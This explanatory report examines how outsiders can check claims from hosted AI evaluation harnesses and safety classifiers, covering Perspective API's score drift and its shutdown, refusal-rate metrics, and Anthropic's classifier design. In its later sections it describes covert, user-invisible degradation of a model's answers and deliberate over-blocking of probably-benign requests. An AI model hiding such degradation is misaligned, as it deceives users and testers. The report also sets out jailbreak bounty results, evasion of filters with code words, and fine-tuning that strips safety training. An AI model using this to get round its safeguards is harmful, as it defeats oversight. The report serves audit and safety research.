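# Outside inspection of hosted AI evaluation and safety systems

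## What it means to inspect, copy and rerun a hosted system

Companies that build large AI models also build the software that tests and guards them. Outside parties, meaning anyone the company does not employ (academics, auditors, regulators, journalists, users), often want to check what the company reports from that software. How much they can check depends on where the software runs and which parts of it the company releases.

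The software falls into three kinds. An evaluation harness is the code that gives a model its test tasks, runs its tools, and collects and scores its answers. Inspect, a freely available harness from the UK's AI Security Institute, comes with many public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). A safety classifier is a separate model or filter that labels text as harmful or harmless, to measure or block it. OpenAI's Moderation service, for example, scores text for categories such as violence. An audit log is the developer's store of records on test runs, monitor alerts, blocked requests and staff actions, including the files a harness writes of what a model or agent did during each run, called run records. An entry in the log might show that a monitor flagged an agent's attempt to reach an outside website at 2 a.m. and that an engineer closed the alert at 9 a.m.

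A hosted system runs on its operator's servers. Users send it requests and receive answers but hold no copy. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, criticises this arrangement, which he calls Service as a Software Substitute. Users also cannot see when the operator changes the system, because a model can keep its name while the software behind it changes.

### What each act can establish

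Inspecting a system means reading to find out how it works, copying it means having one's own working version, and rerunning a test means repeating it and comparing the results. An outsider can often do one of these without the others, and each helps answer different questions.

Inspection can find a fault in the measure itself. *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (Bae, Kil and colleagues, 2026) studies machine translation of a Korean royal archive. The system received a list of Korean readings for the names in each document, drawn from a reference library, and a common way of scoring such systems checks the output against the same library. The library gave the reading "Chim" for a minister named Sim, so the system printed "Chim" and the scorer counted it correct. One model got 94.4% of names right when scored this way, but 34.8% on names that human experts had tagged and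 that were not in its list. Rerunning the circular test would have given 94.4% again, so finding the fault required checking where the answer key came from.

Anyone with a copy of a system can still run it after the operator withdraws the service. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) re-examines the results of a study of how language models parse prompts. It names fifteen models, and on 17 August 2026 its authors could no longer query ten of them. One of the ten was Gemma 3 12B. Google had released its weights (the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model behaves) for download, so anyone who had kept the file could still run it. When a company retires a model that exists only on its own servers, outsiders can never rerun it again.

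Outsiders can have a model's weights and still lack what they need to rerun its published test. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-20b but neither the harness nor the tools behind its published coding score. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes the considerable reverse engineering it took to check that score. Mavrin prompted the model without defining any tools, recorded which tools it tried to call anyway, defined those, and wrote a harness around the model's native message format. He got 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The published figure of 60.7% is well within his margin of error (56.2% to 64.8%).

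A rerun of that kind tests reproducibility, meaning whether the same materials and procedure give the same result again. Replication tests the same claim with new materials, such as fresh questions or a different grader. Usage varies, though, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, uses "replication" for re-running a developer's own test and puts new methods under "robustness". Hosted systems often rule out reproduction and leave only replication with new materials. *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that it could not reproduce the exact numbers because OpenAI had kept updating GPT-3.5 and the original researchers had never released their prompts.

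### A reported refusal rate of 98%

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 980 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 98%. An outsider needs seven things to check this figure fully. The table lists each one and what the outsider can still conclude if only that one is missing.

| Missing item | What an outsider can still conclude |
|---|---|
| Prompts (the 1,000 requests) | Whether the model refuses other harmful requests about as often |
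| Model version | How today's model behaves; a different figure does not refute the old one |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | How the model behaves under the outsider's own instructions |
| Classifier version | How the service as a whole behaves today, but not whether the filter has changed since the test |
| Grader (the person or program that labels each answer) | How a different grader labels the same answers |
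| Scoring rule | How many answers carry each label, but not how the labels became 98% |
| Transcripts | Whether a fresh run gives about 98%, but not which 20 requests got through the first time |

Missing prompts hinder an outside check the least. An outsider can write 1,000 new requests of the same kind, and if the claim is sound, the new figure should fall between about 96.8% and 99.2%, allowing for chance. A lower result would count against the claim, though the developer could still answer that the new requests were harder. A developer can also keep prompts private but make them verifiable later. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) did this in *RefusalBench*, a test by a company that applies AI to science. They put protein-design requests to 19 models and added 15 plainly harmful ones that every model should refuse. They kept the text of the 15 private but published a hash of each,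 a short fingerprint that changes if a single character of the text does. A researcher who later obtains the prompts through approved channels can use the hashes to confirm that they are the originals.

The system prompt and the classifier are easier to overlook. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other wordings of the system prompt on five models, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. In the full test, all four Anthropic models refused the 15 harmful requests every time, and each refusal was a notice from a content filter. The 100% refusal rate therefore describes the service, and nobody outside could tell what the models would have written with the filter off.

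The grader and the scoring rule can change a reported result even when the model's answers stay the same. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight automatic graders on identical answers from two Llama models under attack. On the 520 answers from Llama 3, one grader counted 1.9% as successful attacks and another 7.7%, while a human annotator counted 5.0%. The same answers could therefore support a claim that the model withstood 98% of attacks or that it withstood 92%. Part of the gap was error, since OpenAI's Moderation service flagged refusals that merely mentioned bombs. The cutoff also matters. With a grader that scores harm from 1 to 5, counting every answer scored 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6% across both models, while counting only the 5s gave 1.3%. The models are old and the human labels come from one person, so the exact percentages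 will not carry over to current systems, but the choice of grader and cutoff can change the results for newer models too.

Scoring rules also have to classify ambiguous answers. Nine of the 18 frontier models that Weidener and colleagues compared often hedged and then helped on the riskiest research requests, and a score with only "refused" and "complied" hides this. If 50 of the developer's 980 refusals turned out to be partial help, the strict refusal rate would be 93%. Empty answers are a bigger problem. The rule-based grader that RefusalBench uses for its 15 harmful prompts counts an empty answer as a refusal, which is reasonable when a filter has blocked the reply. But if a technical fault had emptied the replies, the same rule would make a broken service look very cautious.

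If an outsider can have only one item, transcripts are the most useful. For *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks language models by how repetitive their prose is, anyone can run the public scorer on the saved outputs and reproduce the published score log exactly, but nobody can regenerate the outputs exactly, because that would require a list of the run's settings and fixed software versions. Similarly, our outsider can regrade all 1,000 transcripts and check the arithmetic, but can't tell whether the model wrote them on the stated date or whether the developer picked the best of five runs. Without the transcripts or any of the other items, the outsider has to take the company's word for the 98%.

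Publishing information is therefore separate from letting someone verify it. A developer can publish a lot that readers can't test, or publish little and let an assessor test it in private. Buck, who writes about third-party risk assessment at the safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes assessors who produce new facts, for instance by attacking a classifier, from those who analyse evidence the company supplies. He also asks whether a report includes the facts its conclusion rests on. If it gives only the assessor's judgement that private evidence looked fine, readers have to trust the assessor instead of the developer. Placing assessors inside a company under contract and running tests on sealed hardware are two attempts to earn that trust.

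Academic practice is not much better than corporate practice here. Of the 76 papers on attacking language models that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm, and only five developed their own definition. The US standards agency NIST writes in its notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation are "only beginning to emerge".

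### Levels of access to the model

Auditors describe access to the model itself as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access they can send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets them examine the whole model, including its weights and its internal activity as it runs, and train it further.

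Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box access cannot support a rigorous audit. Queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because there are too many possible inputs to test. Black-box auditors also cannot study a system's parts separately; the paper's example is input and output filters. With white-box access, auditors can compute which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer instead of guessing. They can also train the model a little further to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use; a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training almost entirely. Auditors with this access could find out how much of the 98% figure is due to the filter and how easily someone with the weights could lower it.

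The same paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. This category matters more for harnesses and logs, because an auditor who has all of a model's weights might still not know how the developer scored the 1,000 answers.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more value on black-box access. They argue that evidence from queries can be clearly attributed to the system being audited, whereas evidence from code or training data is less conclusive. Query tests are also inexpensive to run, and auditors can keep using them when the developer changes the underlying system. But Cen and Alur call black-box access a minimum and concede that it cannot show whether a developer followed good practice, so the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. They still disagree about how much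 more access auditors need, and Cen and Alur think full access to the whole training process is often unnecessary. For the 98% claim, queries are enough to cast serious doubt on it but not to explain why it failed.

### Why developers keep these systems closed

Developers give four main reasons for closure, and each fits some systems much better than others.

Contamination occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data, so that its score overstates its ability. A model trained on the 1,000 harmful requests might refuse all of them but comply with close variants. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends keeping the questions, the answers or both private. Contamination is a good reason to withhold those parts of a harness, but not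 the grader's instructions or the scoring rule, which a developer can usually publish without revealing the questions.

The reason for secrecy that applies to safety classifiers is that access could help people evade safeguards. Someone with a copy can try thousands of phrasings on their own computer, with no account for the company to suspend. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that documents with details about safeguards could help people exploit them. However, secrecy may protect less than it seems to. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by first working them out on openly available models.

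Concerns about trade secrets and security apply to all three kinds of system, but most directly to the harness, which includes custom tools and internal infrastructure, and to the model behind it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, perfect reproducibility may be infeasible when a test relies on sensitive company property or infrastructure that the company cannot safely share. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) favour deeper access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, but still list model theft and tampering among the dangers of remote evaluation. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries solved this problem long ago, with nuclear inspectors working on site and financial auditors signing confidentiality terms. They add that an AI developer's own staff may be the larger risk, since rivals regularly try to hire them. That reply seems right for a handful of vetted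 auditors, but it does not address access for academics or journalists whom no company has invited.

Users' privacy is a reason to keep audit logs closed, since they may contain real conversations and the actions of named employees. Cen and Alur point out that even regulators in the EU must show that their handling of personal data is necessary and proportionate. But privacy is no reason for the developer to withhold the transcripts of the benchmark run behind the 98%, because its 1,000 requests came from a test set, not from customers.

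## Perspective API, a hosted classifier that researchers used as a measuring tool

The grader was one of the seven things an outsider needed to check the 98% refusal rate. Sometimes the grader is itself a hosted system, run by a third company. Since 2017 researchers have measured how offensive a text is by sending it to Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) Jigsaw has retrained the model, sometimes without announcing it, and will switch the service off at the end of 2026.

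Jigsaw built Perspective API for publishers and forums that received more comments than their moderators could read. A program sends the API a short text and receives a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity". In *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The API can also return scores for insults, profanity, threats and attacks on a person's identity, but most research uses only the toxicity score.

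### From a score to a benchmark result

Sources disagree about what a score of 0.8 means. A GitHub user quotes a passage, apparently from Jigsaw's documentation, that explains it as eight out of ten people finding the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye Perspective API* because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, a mix unlike any real forum. In their view, a score reflects the model's confidence assuming that mix, and does not directly measure how many people would object or how severe the comment is.

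Researchers turn scores into results by choosing a cutoff and counting everything above it as toxic. Many language-model studies use 0.5, while Jigsaw recommended 0.7. Comment software from The Coral Project rejects anything above 0.8 unless the site changes the setting. A comment that scores 0.75 therefore counts as toxic under the first two cutoffs but not the third.

Researchers usually test language models with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 English sentences from the web, each split into a beginning and an ending. The model receives the beginning and writes a continuation, which the researchers send to the API. They then report the toxic fraction, the share of continuations that score above the cutoff. Another common measure, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts.

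HELM, a Stanford benchmark that gives many language models the same tests, uses a smaller version with 1,000 prompts and five continuations of each. If 450 of a model's 5,000 continuations score above 0.5, its toxic fraction is 0.09.

### How the API became a standard

Researchers used Perspective API in large part because it was free. It also answered in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages, and Jigsaw raised the request limit for researchers who asked. The New York Times used a moderation tool built with Jigsaw, which made the API look dependable. Jigsaw (2021) announced that the API was handling 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw also published datasets, papers and some documentation of the model, more than most commercial providers did. Once RealToxicityPrompts and HELM relied on the API, anyone who wanted to compare a new model with earlier ones had a strong reason to use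 it too.

Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering on Perspective API, told Tech Brew (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful text in training data. In OODA Loop's *Google’s Jigsaw was trying to fight toxic speech with AI* (2023), she describes requests to score millions or billions of pieces of text within a day or a week.

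Hartmann and colleagues tried to count the API's academic users. They searched three databases of papers and found 768 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant work, they assessed the full text of 397 papers, of which 229 used or studied the API. They found 12 more by following citations of related datasets, for a total of 241. Of these, 18 critique the tool itself. The other 223 divide as follows.

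| What the researchers used the API for | Papers |
|---|---|
| A baseline to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discourse | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |

The first author assigned the labels by hand. A language model given the same snippets chose the same category about 80% of the time, and the team changed three labels after rechecking the disagreements. The boundaries between categories are therefore somewhat imprecise, and the total is probably too low because the team could not obtain 57 of the papers it wanted to read. The main division is still clear enough. Researchers were testing the API in the 83 baseline papers and relying on it in the other 140, where errors in its scores could become errors in their findings or training data.

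### The same text with a new score

Those 140 papers relied on the API giving the same text the same score from year to year. Jigsaw gave users no way to request an older version of the model. It announced changes in an online group but told members that it could not notify them of every update and that scores might change without notice.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how these updates affected published results. The researchers sent text that language models had already produced to the API again and compared the new scores with the old ones. Because the text was identical, the language models could not have caused any difference.

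In April 2023 they rescored the saved outputs of all 37 models then in HELM, which had been public for about six months. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models. This led to 24 changes in rank, because a model's rank can change when other models' scores do.

OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most. HELM had published a toxic fraction of 0.107, or roughly 535 toxic continuations out of 5,000. On rescoring, the figure was 0.090, or about 450. With a cutoff of 0.5, a continuation whose score fell from 0.53 to 0.47 would stop counting as toxic even though its text had not changed. The 16% drop, a net change of about 85 continuations, moved the model from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic.

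Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, had a toxic fraction of 0.101 both times but fell from 31st to 34th. Someone choosing the less toxic of the two models would have picked text-davinci-002 from HELM's published table and text-curie-001 from the rescored one.

The least toxic models barely moved in the ranking. Cohere's models held most of those top places, and researchers at Cohere and its research lab wrote the study, but the code and data are public, so others could check the calculation. The HELM result mainly undermines comparisons between models with similar scores. In the middle of the table, adjacent models differed by a few thousandths, so a small drift in the API was enough to reorder them.

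Over longer periods the drift was much larger. When RealToxicityPrompts came out in 2020, the API rated 21,744 of its prompts as toxic. In February 2023 it rated 11,676 that way, a fall of 46% (the text of the paper gives 49%, which does not match its table). In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Pozzobon (2023) reports that GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62 on the same saved text.

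Researchers developing methods to make models less toxic often score their own method's output with the current API but copy older methods' scores from earlier papers. Since newer versions of the API tended to give lower scores, a new method can look like an improvement even if it does nothing. For example, UDDIA had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but the same outputs scored 23.6% a few months later. The UDDIA paper had taken its baseline figures from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods' outputs together, UDDIA looked worse relative to the older methods than it had on publication.

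They recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs along with the scores and the date of scoring, so that others can rescore everything at once. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest a control set, a fixed group of texts that the organisers send to the API each time they add a model. If the control scores change, the organisers know that the API has changed and they need to rescore the older models. This works only while the API is running, and it cannot show which version was more accurate.

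### Why Jigsaw had reason to retrain it

Many of the updates were corrections. Soon after launch, the technology site Engadget found that the sentence "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% for toxicity (Fortune, 2017). Jigsaw's researchers published similar failures and ran a public competition to reduce them, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers.

Among the rescored prompts, the 2020 version gave 0.87 to a sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and the 2023 version gave it 0.01. "Are you developing an IoT product" went from 0.78 to 0.02. Other scores rose because the newer version caught swearing that the old one had missed. One went from 0.11 to 0.89. A frozen classifier would have kept these mistakes. It would also have fallen further behind each year as people invented new slurs and coded expressions, and Hartmann and colleagues accept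 that this justified updates.

They object to how Jigsaw made the updates. Retraining prevents researchers from reproducing earlier results only when the new version replaces the old one and nobody else has a copy. If Jigsaw had numbered its versions and kept the old ones available, a publisher could have moderated today's comments with the latest model while a researcher checked a 2020 result with the 2020 model. Keeping old models running costs money, and the provider of a free service might reasonably refuse to spend it. Releasing the weights of retired versions would have passed most of that cost to the people who wanted to use them.

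### Using the API as both target and judge

Researchers also used the API to build datasets that they later scored with it. RealToxicityPrompts selected its sentences by API score, taking 25,000 from each quarter of the scale so that the set would contain equal numbers of mild and extreme sentences. When Pozzobon and colleagues later rescored the sentences with the API, only 5,228 were still in the most toxic quarter, so by the new scores the set was no longer balanced.

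Hartmann and colleagues describe a more serious loop in the making of language models. A developer uses the API to score a large collection of web text, removes whatever it flags and trains a model on the rest. Evaluators then use the same API to score the model's output. Suppose the API wrongly flags a harmless expression common in African-American English, a dialect it is known to over-flag. The filter removes sentences containing the expression, so the model is unlikely to learn to use it. The API then gives this model a better toxicity score than a model that uses the expression harmlessly, and the evaluators can't tell from the scores that the API made a mistake.

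Similar loops arise when researchers train a new classifier on the API's labels and then measure how well it agrees with the API. The Korean name-reading test had the same flaw. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the loop amplifies errors, but they acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative and that they did not measure the size of the effect. An evaluator can avoid the loop by having people label a sample of the model's output, or by using a classifier that was not used to choose the training data.

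### A bias that outsiders could measure but not explain

Black-box access was enough for outsiders to find serious faults in the API. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) scored about 2.7 million tweets from European countries and found that those from Austria, Germany and Switzerland had a median toxicity of 0.075, compared with 0.023 for the rest. To check whether German speakers were ruder, the team machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. At the median, the German version scored 0.085 higher than the English translation.

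Machine translation can soften insults, which would also lower the English scores, but Italian tweets put through the same process scored about the same in both languages. When the team translated Italian tweets into German and English, the German versions again scored higher. Random German Wikipedia summaries, which contain little abuse, also scored higher than English ones.

The effect on moderation depends on the cutoff score. A moderator who removed every tweet scoring above 0.7 would have deleted about ten times as many in German as in English translation. The bias may also account for part of an earlier result. Nogara and colleagues point to a study that used the API on Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory and found German messages more toxic than English ones.

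In German, a handful of values, repeated exactly to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of all scores, whereas scores for other languages formed a smooth curve. This suggests a technical fault in the model. The researchers first suspected letters such as ä and ü, but German tweets without them showed the same spikes, and tweets in Swedish, which also uses ä, did not. They then looked for words that might trigger the odd scores, but two standard classifiers trained on the tweets' vocabulary did no better than chance at predicting which tweets would get them.

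They could not investigate further from outside. With the weights, they could have traced how different sentences got the same score, and with the training data, they could have checked whether the German examples were unusual. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same limit for other biases, noting that outsiders can show that the API flags a dialect too often but cannot tell whether the cause is the people who labelled the training data, their instructions or the texts they saw.

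### What researchers lose when the service closes

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and for higher limits in February 2026, so researchers without an existing account can no longer get access. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and its own mission has shifted to other problems.

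The first reason has some support. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) cites several evaluations in which companies' language models detected harmful content more accurately than the best commercial tools. Forum operators on Discourse, a discussion platform, are already talking about switching to general language models. Moderators can replace the API with anything that works better, but researchers who want to check a result from 2021 need the same classifier that produced it, because a more accurate one will give different scores.

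The closure notice does not mention the model's weights. In August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues were still asking Jigsaw for the weights, the separate versions for each language and the instructions given to annotators, which suggests that Jigsaw had not released them by then. Neither document records a refusal. Jigsaw's 2021 announcement called Perspective "open source", but the open-source material Jigsaw offers is example code, moderation tools and some of the software it used to build its models.

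Jigsaw may have reasons not to release the model or its training data. Some of the training comments came from publishers such as The New York Times, and Hartmann and colleagues ask only for material that Jigsaw has the right to release. A public copy of the model could also help people evade filters that use it. This concern is weaker for a model about to go out of service, although publishers may still use related models. People could also already evade the API without a copy. Nogara and colleagues cite work on German Telegram messages in which well-known antisemitic code words substantially lowered the toxicity score.

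Without the weights, Hartmann and colleagues have saved as many scores as they could. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026 they ran 77 public datasets through the API and obtained scores for 5.9 million texts. Their archive gives an identifier, six scores and the time of the request for each text. It does not include the texts, so researchers have to fetch them from the original datasets, and some old social media posts may no longer be available.

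Researchers can still apply a different cutoff to these scores and check whether a conclusion holds, or run a new classifier on the archived texts and measure how much its scores differ from the API's. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, so they can extend the comparison between 2020 and 2023 to a third date. It also includes several German datasets, in which they could look for the spikes that Nogara and colleagues found.

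The archive provides no scores for new text. A language model released in 2027 will never have a toxicity score comparable with those already in HELM, and nobody will be able to repeat the German translation test on different sentences. garak, a tool for testing language models, includes detectors that send text to Perspective, and these will stop working. Researchers also cannot use the archive to recover the model versions that produced the results in older papers. The archived scores may come from more than one version, since Jigsaw could have updated the model during the three months of scoring and the API does not reveal its version number.

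### Proposals for a replacement

Hartmann and colleagues advise new projects to use downloadable models with clear version numbers, and human labels where possible. None of the existing classifiers they considered meets their two most basic requirements, which are a fixed version that others can cite and a clear statement of what the tool measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it shares much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and it covers seven languages compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's Moderation service is free but hosted, and the company can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest". Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two downloadable models, let users write their own definition of harm, but researchers who use different definitions are measuring different things.

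The paper lists ten requirements for a successor. The technical ones include separate accuracy figures for each language, scores that reflect how much people disagree about a text, and the ability to consider who is speaking to whom. The others concern control of the tool. An independent body should run it, publish its weights, training data and labelling instructions, and take money from several funders so that losing any one of them would not end it. Communities often targeted by abuse should help define toxicity, and outside auditors should check the tool continuously.

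Parts of this already exist. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains an evaluation harness in which every test has a version number that increases whenever a change would alter its results. In 2022 Meta handed Dynabench, a platform for building benchmarks, to the industry non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it. Hartmann and colleagues want Jigsaw to do something similar with Perspective, or at least to help pay for a successor.

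The proposals to record who is speaking to whom, and who labelled each text, would mean collecting more personal data about people who are often already targets of abuse. Funding is another obstacle because grants tend to run out long before a measuring tool stops needing maintenance, and Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate what their version would cost. They also caution against concluding that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors. Jigsaw published enough about its tool for outsiders to find many of its faults, and comparable evidence about the others does not exist.

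## The safety classifiers that guard commercial models

Perspective API only scored text, and its users decided what to do with the scores. AI companies also use classifiers to guard their own models, and a high score blocks the answer. When such a classifier makes a mistake, either a harmful answer gets through or a customer with an ordinary question gets a refusal. Companies publish figures for both kinds of mistake, but outsiders can recompute very few of them.

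### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier checks the user's request before the model begins its answer, and an output classifier checks the answer. An exchange classifier checks the two together. It starts with the request, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. To train them, the company wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules on what to allow and block, and generated artificial training examples from it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most strictly controlled chemicals.

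*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, scores every exchange as the model writes. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed that activity. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a specially trained version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight, and refuses if the result is too high. In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

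OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage checks only whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as biology.

Anthropic's classifier is harder to separate from the model because its probe takes Sonnet 4.5's internal activations as input. An outsider with a copy of the probe but not the model's weights could not run it.

### Was it the model or the classifier?

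A model can also refuse without any classifier, because it was trained to. Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API get some help telling the two kinds of refusal apart. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a normal response marked "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The category shows which classifier blocked the request, but it is sometimes empty. Because the model's own refusals can carry the same mark, as Anthropic notes in a billing guide, an outsider then has no sure way to tell whether a classifier or the model refused.

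Even a clear category does not show what the model would have written. The 15 harmful requests in RefusalBench had the same problem.

The classifiers on two recent models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write may trigger them. Anthropic says it is also factoring in signals of how much it trusts an account. Two researchers who send the same prompt could therefore get different results.

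Many blocked requests go to a less capable model instead of ending in a refusal. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that the API response names the model that answered, and that Inspect, the institute's harness, records it. A tester who overlooks the substitution could publish a score for one model that partly reflects another model's answers.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) disclosed that the service would weaken its answers to requests about building advanced language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the card's statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, after researchers protested, the company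 apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics cited the risk to academic benchmarking. A deliberately weakened answer looks like an answer from a weaker model, so a tester could easily have recorded the safeguard as a lack of ability. Outsiders learned about the safeguard from one paragraph in a 319-page document, not from their own tests.

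### Which published figures an outsider can recompute

Some classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, are available for download. gpt-oss-safeguard judges text against a policy its user writes, so another researcher needs both the weights and that policy to repeat a result. OpenAI's hosted Moderation endpoint returns scores to developers, who decide what to block.

| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Added computing cost |
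|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (hosted) | Only with Anthropic's attack records and the version it tested | Only with Anthropic's traffic records | Only the ratios between published figures |
| OpenAI Moderation (hosted) | For today's version, with the outsider's own labelled texts | For today's version, with the outsider's own labelled texts | No |
| Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard (downloadable) | Yes, if the developer's test set is public | Yes, if the developer's test set is public | Yes, by running the classifier on similar hardware |

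An outsider can measure the error rates of a downloadable classifier but cannot determine from it how a particular company uses it, because the company chooses the policy and the cutoff and may have trained its copy further.

For its first system, Anthropic reported that the share of successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and the system required 23.7% more computation. For the successor, it reports roughly 1% more computation and one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts by paid attackers. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. An answer counted as detailed if it was at least half as complete as an unguarded model's answer.

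Outsiders cannot repeat those 198,000 attempts, but they can check which conclusions the counts support. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design, or 0.019 per thousand, compared with 0.005 per thousand for the successor. But the successor's rate rests on a single vulnerability, and its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028, so the figures suggest an improvement but don't establish it. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments between some rounds. Paid attackers found no universal jailbreak (a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field) in an intermediate version, but experts working outside the bounty programme did.

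The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Two of their intermediate designs refused less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed far more compute.

Outsiders can use one part of the method. The researchers set the cutoff for each experimental classifier using WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations. Anyone could send the same requests to the live service and count the refusals. This would measure today's classifier rather than the one in the paper, but repeating the count every few months would show whether refusals were rising.

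### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests. In a million requests, 100 would be harmful, and the classifier would flag about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Even if it caught all 100 harmful requests, 98% of the requests it blocked would be harmless. A higher catch rate cannot fix this, because so few requests are harmful. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would reduce the false alarms to about 500, which is still five for each harmful request.

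The paper defines Anthropic's 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system refused, including harmful ones, although the company's summary calls it the refusal rate on "harmless queries". That is 500 refusals per million queries. If only 10 of the million were harmful, at least 490 of the refusals were mistakes, but if 500 were harmful and the system refused them all, none were. The figure therefore shows that the system wrongly refused at most about 0.05% of harmless queries, but it doesn't show whether most blocked users had done anything wrong.

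To estimate what share of refusals are mistakes, an outsider would need a random sample of refused exchanges, with the text, category, date and classifier version for each. People independent of the company would label each exchange without seeing the classifier's score. The share they labelled harmless would be the estimate.

Harmful requests that got through are much harder to count. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about one harmful request, whether or not the classifier caught it. An outsider could find missed requests more efficiently by sampling heavily from exchanges that the probe escalated and the second stage then released. The outsider would also need a large sample of the traffic that the probe never escalated, since the probe misses some attacks. Weighting the results would require the total number of exchanges in each group. Because these are customers' conversations,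 the outsider would probably have to label the samples on the company's own systems.

The assessors would also have to decide what counts as a mistake. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The biology classifier is meant to stop professional work on viruses, toxins and molecular design, because the same knowledge could help someone build a weapon. Blocking a drug developer's request is therefore correct by Anthropic's definition. An outsider who counted every refused scientist as a false alarm would report a much higher error rate from the same records.

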